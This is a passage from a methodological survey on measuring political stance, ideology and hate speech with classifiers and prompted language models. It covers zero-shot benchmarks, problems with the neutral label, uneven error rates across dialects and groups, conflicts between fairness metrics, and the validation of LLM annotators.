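New targets are normal in politics. A researcher following the debate over a month-old deportation bill, for example, may have no labelled posts about it. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) notes that a classifier trained on several targets can share information between them, especially if they are closely related, but can still only label those targets. Labelling stance on other targets takes a zero-shot system, usually a prompted model.

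The largest recent test is an Arabic competition that Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026) describe in *StanceEval 2026*. The training tweets were about COVID-19 vaccines, digital transformation and women's empowerment. One track tested on tweets about women driving, a topic related to women's empowerment. The other tested on two unrelated targets, electric cars and a three-term school year, and excluded the tweets about women's empowerment from training. The competition ranked systems by the average of their F1 scores for "favor" and "against".

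| System | Women driving | Electric cars and school terms |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Organisers' best prompted model | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Organisers' best fine-tuned classifier | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Winning team, with "none" in the average | 0.66 | 0.88 |

Large language models took the top places, and fine-tuned Arabic versions of BERT mostly finished lower. The winner on women driving combined the votes of six prompted models. The winner on the unrelated targets combined two fine-tuned language models with a prompted model that received similar labelled examples along with each tweet.

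Teams scored higher on the unrelated targets than on the related one, contrary to what most researchers would expect. Albalawi and colleagues warn that the two tracks are not a controlled comparison. Seventy percent of the tweets about school terms opposed the change, often bluntly, while the tweets about women driving were evenly split and full of sarcasm and conditional support. The tweets' difficulty probably mattered more than the target's similarity to the training data.

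Some teams also used information that a researcher studying the bill would not have. One worked out from the published leaderboard scores which labels its system was confusing, and adjusted the system. Another matched its predictions to the published number of tweets with each label. Leaving out each training target in turn, as one participant did, gives a more realistic estimate of performance on a new target. That participant found that validating on targets already in the training data greatly overestimated the score on women driving.

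Li, Ning and colleagues tested newer systems in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (September 2026). They compared Jev, a decision model that picks from a fixed list of labels, with four general-purpose models and two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. The test sets were VAST and ZS-CSD, a collection of Chinese conversations in which every test target is new. The table gives macro-F1 over all three labels.

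| System | VAST | Chinese conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.799 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.6, prompted | 0.781 | 0.736 |
| Jev | 0.779 | 0.584 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 0.745 | 0.724 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, prompted | 0.740 | 0.569 |

The fine-tuned classifier still led on VAST, by 0.018. This lead is fragile because it comes from a single training run, the VAST test set mixes unseen topics with topics that have a few training examples, and the prompted models ran with their reasoning switched off. On the Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 led the same fine-tuned classifier by 0.127. The meaning of a reply there often depends on the message it answers, so "Exactly" can be for or against the target. Jev confused "for" with "against" 373 times in 2,584 conversations, compared with 35 times for GPT-5.6. The whole VAST test cost 7 cents with Jev and $3.90 with GPT-5.6, so Jev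 is a sensible choice for single posts, but its errors on conversations make it a poor one for threads.

#### Which texts defeat the models

An average over a dataset hides the fact that some texts need much more inference than others. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, built an index of this difficulty. GPT-4o-mini rated each pair of text and target from 0 to 4 on seven questions, which covered whether the text names the target, whether it is mainly about the target, how indirectly it expresses the stance, how much background knowledge and conversational context it takes to understand, how debatable the label is, and how far the tone departs from the stance. The index is then:

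index = 0.65 × (average rating ÷ 4) + 0.35 × (highest rating ÷ 4)

The second term lets a single severe difficulty raise the index. If the tweet about Jeb Bush, with Donald Trump as the target, gets 4 for not naming Trump and 2, 2, 3, 0, 1 and 2 on the other questions, the average is 2 and the index is 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.675.

Niu and Zhang combined the texts from SemEval-2016 and VAST that express a stance, and found that accuracy was 76% where the index was below 0.45, 61% between 0.45 and 0.70, and 32% above 0.70. On the hardest texts, the models tended to answer "none". On 187 hard tweets from SemEval-2016, a plain instruction gave 58% accuracy, and none of the more elaborate methods Niu and Zhang tested did better. Adding examples lowered accuracy to 47%, and a debate between simulated cultural camps lowered it to 31%.

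Language models produced all of the index's ratings, and although three of them agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77), no human has checked the ratings. The models tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, date from 2024 or earlier. On texts with an index between 0.4 and 0.5, GPT-4o was 70% accurate and GPT-4o-mini 42%, so current models may well do better on the hardest texts too. The index is most useful for deciding which posts a human should check. A model's benchmark scores are probably a fair guide if a researcher's posts about the bill mostly name it, but probably too high if the posts mostly talk about borders and boats.

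#### When the system must also find the target

In all these tests, the researcher supplies the target. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead had systems identify every target in posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and the stance toward each. This suits researchers who don't know in advance what people are arguing about. About 62% of the 70,931 posts contained more than one target, so a single label per post would have lost much of the content.

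The best fine-tuned model scored 67.0 out of 100 for finding the targets, compared with 54.1 for a prompted GPT-4o. On stance, the best F1 was 0.79 for a fine-tuned model and 0.74 for GPT-4o. These stance figures cover only posts where the system had found the targets, so a system that finds only the easy targets could still score well.

Part of the lead over GPT-4o on targets may reflect wording. The score rewards word overlap with the reference answer, and GPT-4o usually listed about the right number of targets but phrased them differently. Three small language models also produced the first versions of the reference answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, got the best target score after fine-tuning, and even without it scored 61.9, well above GPT-4o.

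### What "neutral" mixes together

Consider four invented posts about the deportation bill:

- "Parliament votes on the deportation bill on Tuesday." The post has no stance.
- "The bill would speed up decisions, but it is cruel to families." The stance is balanced.
- "So this is the bill we've all been waiting for." The author may be for or against it, and a reader can't tell.
- "The buses were late again this morning." The post isn't about the bill.

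Most datasets give all four posts the same label. Mohammad and colleagues asked annotators to separate neutral authors from tweets with no clue to the author's stance, but fewer than 1% of the tweets were truly neutral, so they merged the two groups into "neither". They also set aside the 28% of items on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed, which probably include many unclear tweets. Li, Ning and colleagues' prompt for Jev defines neutral texts as those that have no discernible stance, are unrelated, merely report information or are too ambiguous.

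Other teams set different rules for labelling and excluding posts. The Japanese tweet dataset in *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection* has a separate label for "irrelevant" and counts criticism or praise of both sides as neutral, but excludes posts too brief to judge. The Weibo project removed 36,379 posts, a third of its collection, for reasons including ambiguity and the lack of a clear target. A researcher who collects real posts can't exclude the unclear ones so easily, because they are part of the public debate.

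The four kinds of post have different implications for a study of opinion. A balanced post is evidence that its author has mixed views, a news report is evidence of attention to the issue, and an unclear post may hide strong opposition. If a model labels the third post above "neutral" because it fails to detect the tone, a researcher who reads "neutral" as moderation will wrongly count the post's author as a moderate.

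Leaving neutral posts out of a dataset raises the scores. Suppose a classifier labels 300 posts about the bill as follows:

| Reference label | Labelled "for" | Labelled "against" | Labelled "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Against | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Neither | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The F1 is 0.74 for "for", 0.74 for "against" and 0.59 for "neither", so the macro-F1 is 0.69. Many stance papers follow the SemEval-2016 competition and average only the first two, which gives 0.74. Labelling a neutral post "for" still lowers this average, because it reduces the precision of "for", but the poor F1 on "neither" is left out. If the dataset contained no neutral posts and the classifier had to choose a side, it might get half of its 20 undecided posts right, which would make 170 of 200 correct and give a score of 0.85. The classifier's ability to recognise support and opposition is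 the same in all three cases.

In StanceEval, the winning system on the topic of women driving had an average F1 of 0.90 over "favor" and "against", but 0.66 when "none" was included. This implies an F1 of about 0.20 on "none", the label for about 34 of the 352 test tweets. Many systems in the competition labeled news headlines and factual reports "favor" or "against" instead of "none", perhaps because the ranking score did little to penalize this.

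The P-Stance dataset has no neutral label, and *P-Stance* reports a best macro-F1 of 0.81. In Garg and Caragea's tests, BERTweet scored 0.79 on P-Stance and 0.64 on SemEval-2016, with both scores averaged over the same two labels. P-Stance has eight times as many training tweets, so the missing label can't account for the whole gap. But a P-Stance classifier applied to a random sample of tweets that mention Trump will label every tweet as for or against him, including news headlines.

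Stronger models still confuse neutral posts with posts that take a side. In the Chinese conversations, this confusion accounted for 620 of GPT-5.6's 655 errors. This suggests that annotators should answer separate questions about whether a post concerns the target, whether it takes a position, and which one, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer to each. Researchers can merge the answers later to compare their results with a published benchmark.

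### Ideology and party labels

Researchers also use classifiers to label a text or its author as left or right, or as belonging to a party. Ideology is harder to check than stance, because it is a pattern across many issues and a single post may touch on none of them. Most projects use a proxy as the reference label instead of having annotators judge ideology directly. The proxy is usually the party of the politician who gave the speech, the rating of the outlet that published the article, or the way users describe themselves in their profiles.

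Each proxy introduces its own errors. A Republican senator's nonpartisan speech in honour of a local fire brigade is labelled "Republican". An outlet's rating applies to its sports pages as well as its editorials. People who put "conservative" in a profile are more interested in politics than most people who vote conservative. Inferring stance from party also causes errors, since a classifier that treats "Republican" as meaning "against abortion" will mislabel every Republican who supports abortion rights.

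In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (2013), Cohen and Ruths showed that the measured accuracy of political orientation classifiers depends heavily on which users they are tested on. Earlier studies had reported accuracies above 90% at telling left from right, but they had tested on people who often discuss politics, because researchers can easily look up those people's politics. Cohen and Ruths applied the standard methods to three groups of Twitter users, ranging from politicians to people who rarely discuss politics. Accuracy on the last group was barely 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. They also found that a classifier trained on users with one level of political engagement couldn't classify users with another.

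Speeches in Congress are a popular source of training data because every speaker has a known party. Yu, Kaufmann and Diermeier (2008), in *Classifying Party Affiliation from Political Speech*, found that classifiers trained on 2005 House speeches also worked on Senate speeches from that year, but classifiers trained on Senate speeches did not work on House speeches. The House classifiers also did worse on older Senate speeches than on recent ones, since the issues on the agenda change.

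Classifiers transfer less well beyond Congress. In *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, Yan, Das and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on the Congressional Record, partisan news sites, and conservative and liberal wikis, then tested each on the other sources. The classifiers did very well on held-out texts from their own source but generally poorly on the others. Those trained on Congress had some success with the media sites, but those trained on the other sources could not predict a legislator's party. Between legislators' speeches and their press releases, party was highly predictable, but a legislator's position within the party was not predictable at all. A high score for predicting party is therefore weak evidence that a classifier measures how conservative or liberal someone is.

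Prompted models have the same problem, because they also need reference labels. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, used news articles that in-house experts at AllSides, a company that rates media bias, had labelled left, center or right. These labels are better than most proxies because the experts rated each article as well as each outlet. With prompting, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.50 and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.55. After fine-tuning on AllSides labels, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.72. Random guessing among three equally common labels would score about 0.33.

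Both models are well behind current ones, which might narrow the gap without fine-tuning. But some of the gain from fine-tuning probably came from learning how AllSides assigns its labels, just as a model trained on HatEval learned that dataset's rule about targeted hate. "Center" is ambiguous in the same way as "neutral", since an article can get the label by reporting without comment, giving both sides equal space or arguing for a moderate position. A researcher who uses the fine-tuned classifier should report that it measures ideology as rated by AllSides, and should check a sample of articles from outlets not in the training data.

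## Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A classifier with a good average score can still make many more mistakes about some groups than about others. It over-flags a group if it marks too much of the group's ordinary speech as hateful, and under-protects a group if it misses too much of the hate aimed at that group. Over-flagging harms the people who write the posts and under-protection harms the people the posts target, so each error needs its own test posts. The figures below are invented.

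| Harm | Test posts | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-flagging | 1,000 harmless posts in African American English | 120 | False-positive rate of 12% |
| Over-flagging | 1,000 harmless posts in Standard American English | 60 | False-positive rate of 6% |
| Under-protection | 400 hateful posts against disabled people | 180 | Recall of 45% |
| Under-protection | 400 hateful posts against women | 300 | Recall of 75% |

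Here the groups' false-positive rates differ by 6 percentage points, which measures over-flagging, and their recall differs by 30 points, which measures under-protection.

A classifier that flags almost nothing in a language will have a low false positive rate there, even though it misses most of the harmful text. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated when researchers report only false positives. Two of the three work for Tuteliq, a moderation vendor, but the point follows from how false positive rates are calculated.

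Comparing many groups also produces gaps by chance. If a classifier has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless post from any of eleven groups, and researchers test 100 harmless posts from each, the highest and lowest measured false-positive rates will typically differ by about 9 percentage points. A large gap between the best-served and worst-served groups therefore means little without the number of posts tested per group.

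### African American English

The best-known evidence of over-flagging concerns African American English, which many, but not all, Black Americans speak. Sabadin and colleagues summarise two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or if its author identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, and all five classifiers predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English than in Standard American English.

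A classifier can flag one group's tweets more often without having a higher false-positive rate for that group, because the two sets of tweets could contain different amounts of abuse. Sap and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment that kept the tweets the same. They told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, and those annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. So part of the bias came from the labelling. The experiment can't show which labels were right, since annotators who knew the dialect may have understood the tweets better or may have hesitated to criticise a Black author.

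Later studies rewrite the same text in several dialects and count how often the label changes. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) did this with 3,000 sentences and five varieties of English. GPT-4 Turbo changed its label for 8–11% of the rewritten sentences, and the older GPT-3.5 for 20–23%. Adding only a phrase such as "The Jamaican person said" to the original sentence changed about 2% of GPT-4 Turbo's labels. Testing a model by stating the speaker's identity can therefore understate its sensitivity to dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) also found that stated identity and dialect had different effects on chatbots, which refused more requests when users said they were Black and almost none when users wrote in dialect.

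Not all of these label changes are evidence of bias against a minority. Rewriting sentences in British slang changed GPT-4 Turbo's labels slightly more often than rewriting them in African American English did. A small language model did the rewriting, and it sometimes changed the meaning. For example, it turned a threat to shoot children into the suggestion that "a good ol' fashioned British bashing" would sort them out. A classifier then changed the sentence's label from hateful to not hateful, as a human reader might.

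The direction of the error also varies between systems. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of the filters that screen requests to image generators, used prompts translated into dialect. One filter's false-positive rate was 15.6% in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but 8.0% in Jamaican English. Another filter caught less of the toxic content when it was in dialect. These filters look for more than hate speech, so the rates won't carry over to a hate speech classifier, but a team that has tested one dialect can't assume anything about the next.

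### Reclaimed slurs

The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on who is using it, as when a gay comedian might use one in a joke about himself. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and Perspective on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. The posts came from the corpus in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), where at least five members of the targeted community judged each post.

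Agreement between the models and the community's majority label was poor, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. It was worst for the n-word, where nearly every system had a negative kappa, meaning worse agreement than chance. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model, both with definitions added to the prompt, were more accurate than labeling every post as reclaimed. WildGuard, a moderation model for chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

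The community annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, whereas a system that sees only the text lacks this information. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Davidson (2026) gave models a hate speech policy and simulated posts that varied the slur and the author's demographics, and compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people. The larger models came close to human judgement, though demographic biases remained. In an earlier version, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, GPT-4o recognised the norms on who may use a reclaimed slur. Missing context therefore probably explains many of the failures that Chance and Chang found. A platform could give a model the author's profile, but the identity claimed there may be false.

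### Identity words in commercial services

A classifier can also wrongly flag posts that merely mention a group. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. They used four datasets, including ToxiGen, where the hate is mostly implied, and HateXplain, where more of it is explicit. The table shows how often the services flagged harmless texts and missed hateful ones.

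| Service | ToxiGen: false positives | ToxiGen: missed | HateXplain: false positives | HateXplain: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
| Google | 39% | 36% | 77% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 64% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% | about 54% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective | 1% | 75% | 42% | 21% |

Hartmann and colleagues list OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33%, but the 70.3% accuracy they report for it on balanced data implies a miss rate of about 54%.

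The results by group are more uneven. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of those 200. Most of the services missed much of the hate against disabled people.

Such differences could arise because posts about one group are harder to classify than posts about another. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues took 34 pairs of identity words, such as a word for a minority and its majority counterpart, swapped them within the same sentence, and compared the scores. Words for LGBTQ+ people raised the score in every service and sample, and "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for women and Black people had comparatively small effects. In most samples, words for Latino people lowered the score relative to "white".

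The likely cause is the training data, as with swearing. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the neutral identity words were labeled hateful. Relying on such words led the services to flag harmless descriptions of gay or Jewish people and to miss attacks that referred to a group by an unfamiliar nickname or didn't name it. Sabadin and colleagues similarly argue that over-flagging and under-protection both come from judging a post by its vocabulary instead of by what it does.

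Replacing one service with another changes the errors without necessarily reducing them. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems and found that the choice of system largely determines what counts as hate speech. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work, some of the 1.3 million test sentences were positive but contained a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people." Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful, while others went by the overall sentiment. Whether flagging such a sentence is an error depends on the codebook, since a policy that bans all slurs would require it.

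### Dialect and writing style in stance detection

Stance errors can also fall unevenly. If a classifier misreads one group's posts more often, a poll built on its labels will misstate that group's opinions. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) tested five prompted models, the strongest of them GPT-3.5, on tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders that another program had sorted into two dialects. For each stance, they measured the difference in recall between the dialects, where recall is the share of tweets with that stance that the model labelled correctly.

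The results section is a better guide to dialect bias than the abstract, which gives the link between African American English and opposition to Trump as an example of a significant stereotype. The results section reports "very little bias" by dialect, and only one of the five models, FLAN-T5, showed that link. Of nearly 21,000 tweets, only 339 were in African American English, or about 56 for each combination of politician and stance. With groups that small, a model that labelled 80% of tweets correctly in both dialects would still show an average gap of about 0.04 by chance. The measured average gaps were between 0.04 and 0.09.

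The effect of writing style was larger. On posts about marijuana from a debating site, most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition when the post used short words and sentences. For Mistral 7B, the gap reached 0.4. A researcher using that model would undercount opponents of marijuana who write simply. These groups were also small, and all five models are now old, so the finding is mainly a reason to check writing style as well.

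### Political sides

A difference in removal rates between two parties' supporters does not by itself show bias, because one side may break the rules more often. Critics of moderation often cite such differences, for example when a platform deletes twice as many posts from one party's supporters as from the other's. Suppose a platform applies one classifier, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, to 10,000 posts from each party's supporters.

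| Supporters of | Posts that break the rules | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 300 | 240 | 97 | 3.4% |
| Party B | 100 | 80 | 99 | 1.8% |

The classifier makes errors at the same rate for both sides, but it removes almost twice as many posts from Party A's supporters. Equal removal rates would not prove fairness, because if the platform had removed 1.8% of each side's posts, it would have been far more lenient toward rule-breakers in Party A than toward those in the other party.

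To show bias, researchers need a random sample of posts from each political side, including posts the classifier did not flag. Annotators with mixed politics should label the sample under the platform's written policy, without seeing who wrote each post, because annotators' beliefs affect their labels. A difference between the two sides in false-positive rate or recall is evidence of bias. Pournaki and Olbrich found that right-leaning German accounts posted more antagonizing tweets, but this shows a difference in conduct only if their model made errors at similar rates on both sides.

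Matched pairs provide stronger evidence about the cause. If a classifier flags "Greens are vermin" but not "National Party voters are vermin", differences in conduct can't explain it. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which tested whether political prompts change hate speech labels, limits its claims on the grounds that causal claims about harm to groups need matched targets and counterfactual tests. Matching has limits because some insults have no exact counterpart; "fascist" and "communist", for example, differ in more than which side they attack.

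Neither test evaluates the policy itself. A rule that bans comparing immigrants to animals, but allows the same comparison for voters, will remove more posts from whichever side writes more about immigration, even if the platform applies it perfectly. People who object to that outcome dispute the definition of hate speech, and error rates can't settle that dispute.

#### Models with a political persona

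Instructions in the prompt can introduce a political slant. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, asked models to adopt invented personas and fill in a political questionnaire, then kept the personas whose answers were furthest to the left or right. The models then used each of these personas to label 688 Reddit posts that attack political groups. The dataset labels all of these posts as hateful, so the share a model flags is its recall, which the table gives for two sizes of Llama 3.1.

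| Group attacked | 8B, left persona | 8B, right persona | 70B, left persona | 70B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 42% | 61% | 41% |
| Conservatives | 56% | 42% | 54% | 62% |
| Right-wingers | 57% | 43% | 63% | 76% |

With a left persona, the small model flagged more content of every kind. The large model and Qwen2.5-32B both protected the persona's own side, whether left or right. Personas hardly changed the models' accuracy on a general hate speech dataset, so an overall score would not have revealed the slant.

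None of the 688 posts was harmless, so the results don't show how often each persona would flag ordinary political criticism. Civelli and colleagues also don't break down results by target for the models without a persona, so it's unclear whether the left personas, the right personas or both moved away from the default. The personas were also extreme. Still, a moderation prompt should not give the model a political identity, and a team that uses any persona should test it on matched attacks against both sides.

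Safety training may make models less sensitive to political personas. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared models that had the usual safety training with "uncensored" models that had little of it. The safety-trained models were more accurate (69.0% against 64.1%), and political personas changed their answers less. All the models were overconfident and poor at interpreting irony, and their performance differed markedly between targeted groups. They caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. A model that resists personas can also still be biased, because it can give the same slanted judgement whatever the prompt.

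### When the reference labels are biased

All these checks depend on the reference labels. Suppose experts from a community read 1,000 posts in its dialect and call 50 hateful, while a crowd of outsiders calls 100 hateful, including the same 50. A classifier trained on the crowd's labels that reproduces them exactly has no errors when scored against those labels, but 50 false positives when scored against the experts' labels.

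| Reference labels | Harmless posts | Harmless posts flagged | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 900 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Community experts | 950 | 50 | 5.3% | 50% |

The classifier matches the crowd's labels perfectly, but half of its flags are wrong according to the experts' labels. If the crowd and the experts agree about posts in standard English, an audit that uses the crowd's labels will find no gap between the dialects, although the true gap is 5.3 points.

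The crowd's labels would also lead a team to choose the wrong classifier. Measured against those labels, a better classifier that flagged only the experts' 50 posts would have a recall of 50% and an F1 of 0.67, while the copy would have an F1 of 1. Collecting more labels from the same crowd won't help if the outsiders all misread the dialect in the same way.

Errors of this kind occur in real audits. Hartmann and colleagues reread 928 of the services' apparent false alarms and 1,086 of their apparent misses. They judged that 2–13% of the false alarms were in fact hateful and 7–12% of the misses were harmless, depending on the service.

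Community experts can disagree too. The corpus of reclaimed slurs keeps every annotator's answer without naming a correct one, so Chance and Chang had to take a majority vote to score the models. Researchers who do the same should report how divided the community was.

### Why the measures of fairness conflict

Researchers use several definitions of fairness between groups. Dubreuil and colleagues call equal recall "equal opportunity" and equal precision "predictive parity". Another definition requires equal false-positive rates. When prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect classifier can't satisfy all three.

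Suppose two groups each write 10,000 posts, and 10% of group A's posts and 2% of group B's are hateful. A classifier has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate for both groups.

| | Hateful posts | Correct flags | Harmless posts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 800 | 9,000 | 450 | 64% |
| Group B | 200 | 160 | 9,800 | 490 | 25% |

The classifier makes errors at the same rates for both groups, but a flag on a post from group B is much more likely to be wrong than a flag on a post from group A. To raise precision for group B to 64% without changing recall, the team would have to cut the group's false alarms from 490 to 90. This would lower its false-positive rate to 0.9%, compared with 5% for group A.

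If both false-positive rates stay at 5%, precision can be equal in the two groups only if recall is very different. Even if the classifier found all 200 hateful posts in group B, its precision there would be only 200 ÷ 690, or 29%. To bring precision for group A down to 29%, it would have to find just 184 of that group's 1,000 hateful posts, or 18%. A perfect classifier avoids the conflict because it has no false positives, so its precision is 100% in both groups.

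A team has to choose which measure to equalize across groups, and the choice depends on who bears the error. The false-positive rate matters most to harmless authors, because it is their risk of having a post removed. Recall matters most to targets of hate, and precision to moderators deciding how far to trust a flag. For automatic removal, equal false-positive rates between groups of authors are usually the better goal, and the team should also measure recall for each targeted group. A team that reports only equal precision could be removing harmless posts from one group several times as often as from another.

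### Remedies

Relabelling should come first because it is the only remedy that corrects biased reference labels. Community experts should relabel a random sample of dialect posts, including posts that the crowd did not label hateful. In the example of 1,000 dialect posts, a sample of 500 would contain about 25 that the crowd had wrongly labelled hateful, which is enough to reveal the problem. If relabelling the test set reveals a gap, the training labels need correcting too.

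Balancing identity terms weakens the link between a word and the hateful label. If 850 of 1,000 training sentences with the word "gay" are hateful, adding 700 harmless ones makes the split even. The team can repeat the swap test to see whether the word still raises the score. It should also check recall, because the classifier may now miss some attacks it used to catch through the word alone. Balancing does not address errors caused by dialect grammar, or help the classifier detect implied hate that contains no identity word.

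Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise false-positive rates without retraining. If a classifier flags 12% of harmless dialect posts and 6% of others, the team can raise the threshold for dialect posts until both rates are 6%. But recall on hateful dialect posts will fall, perhaps from 80% to 65%, and Sabadin and colleagues warn that lower sensitivity to a dialect leaves its speakers less protected. The platform would also have to infer each author's dialect or group, which is intrusive and error-prone, and treating posts differently by group is open to objection. Sometimes the problem is that the shared threshold is too high. Perspective missed 75% of the hate in ToxiGen although it ranked the texts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught much more.

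A team using a prompted model can add an exception for reclaimed slurs to the prompt. When Chance and Chang added definitions, four systems got better at recognising reclaimed use and two got worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64, but mostly because it scored everything as less hateful. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, which raises the risk of missing real attacks.

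Appeals can restore individual posts, but they can help some groups more than others because they depend on authors who know how to appeal and expect to be heard. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 500 posts from each of two groups and grants every appeal. If authors appeal 40% of the removals in one group and 10% in the other, 300 posts from the first group and 450 from the second stay down. Reviewers who misread the dialect the way the crowd did will also reject valid appeals. A platform can reduce both problems by having community experts review a random sample of removals, whether or not the authors appealed. Neither appeals nor these reviews help the targets of hate that the classifier missed, because both cover only posts that the platform removed.

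## Using a large language model as the annotator

Trained annotators and community experts are too slow and expensive to label millions of posts. Many researchers now paste the codebook into a prompt, have a large language model label every text, and ask people to label a small sample as a check.

A typical case is *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), which measures how often people bring politics to chatbots. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the same codebook to the users' messages in 4.3 million conversations. The analysis used GPT-4.1-mini's labels, with Claude's for comparison. Against human labels on 3,000 messages, GPT-4.1-mini had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.92.

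Those figures describe the sample, which differs a lot from the collection. People labelled 43% of the sample political, whereas the model found politics in only 3.9% of conversations. The model wrongly flagged 21% of the sample's non-political messages. If it had done so at that rate across the collection, it would have found politics in at least a fifth of conversations. The sample must therefore contain unusually many borderline messages, and without weights it gives no estimate of precision for the whole collection.

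### Validating the whole set-up

The human check tests the model and the codebook together. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, treat them as one system because a change to either can change the labels. The system also includes the model's exact version, its settings and the rules for turning its output into a label.

Researchers can easily overlook the rules for converting a model's answers into labels. If a model writes "Not hateful, because the author is quoting the insult", a program that searches for the word "hateful" will record the wrong label. Researchers also need a rule for refusals, because Mistral Large often declined when Fasching and Lelkes asked it to score sentences containing slurs. Dropping these cases removes many of the worst posts from the data, and counting them as harmless adds false negatives.

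Versions of a model that share a name can also differ in more than size. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, found that DeepSeek R1 did better with 8 billion parameters than with 14 or 32 billion. Its developers had built the 8-billion version on Meta's Llama and the other two on Alibaba's Qwen, but the download names did not show this.

### The case for models as annotators

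Nakamura and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for using a large language model as the annotator. They took one yes-or-no category from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts at random for each. Thirteen models and three doctoral students labelled these texts using the same codebooks. The table shows average Krippendorff's alpha, leaving out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse than the others.

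| Tasks | Students with one another | Models with students |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher agreement among students | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower agreement among students | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. In the seven tasks with higher agreement, two models picked at random would disagree on about 8% of the texts on which the students were unanimous and 25% of those on which the students disagreed. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts or rules, which affect people and models alike.

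Nakamura and colleagues tested the effect of the rules by rewriting one codebook, on whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students. Two of the smallest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

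They also recruited 165 crowdworkers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one task. The crowdworkers agreed with the students consistently less than the models did, so a recent model is probably the better annotator for projects that would otherwise hire crowdworkers. Crowdworkers labelled many datasets, including the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

The comparison with experts is weaker because the three students were the researchers themselves and labelled without training, practice or discussion. Nakamura and colleagues say that a trained team would probably agree more. In an example from Tai and Li, the team behind a codebook on how politicians claim credit for European Union decisions reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while outsiders working only from its published text reached about 0.43. A model that matches untrained readers may therefore fall well short of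 a trained team.

With 100 texts per task, alpha is also unstable for rare categories. If two annotators each mark five texts and three of them are the same, alpha is 0.58. If one annotator unmarks one of those three, alpha drops to 0.42.

The rewritten codebook is only one case. The students wrote the revision themselves and applied it to texts they had already labelled, so it might help new annotators less on new texts.

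None of the 14 tasks is about hate speech or sarcasm, and few involve stance. Emotive rhetoric, the hardest category, may be the closest to these in how much it depends on interpretation. The students agreed no better than chance on it (alpha = −0.02), so a model can match them without measuring anything.

### Whether the model follows the codebook

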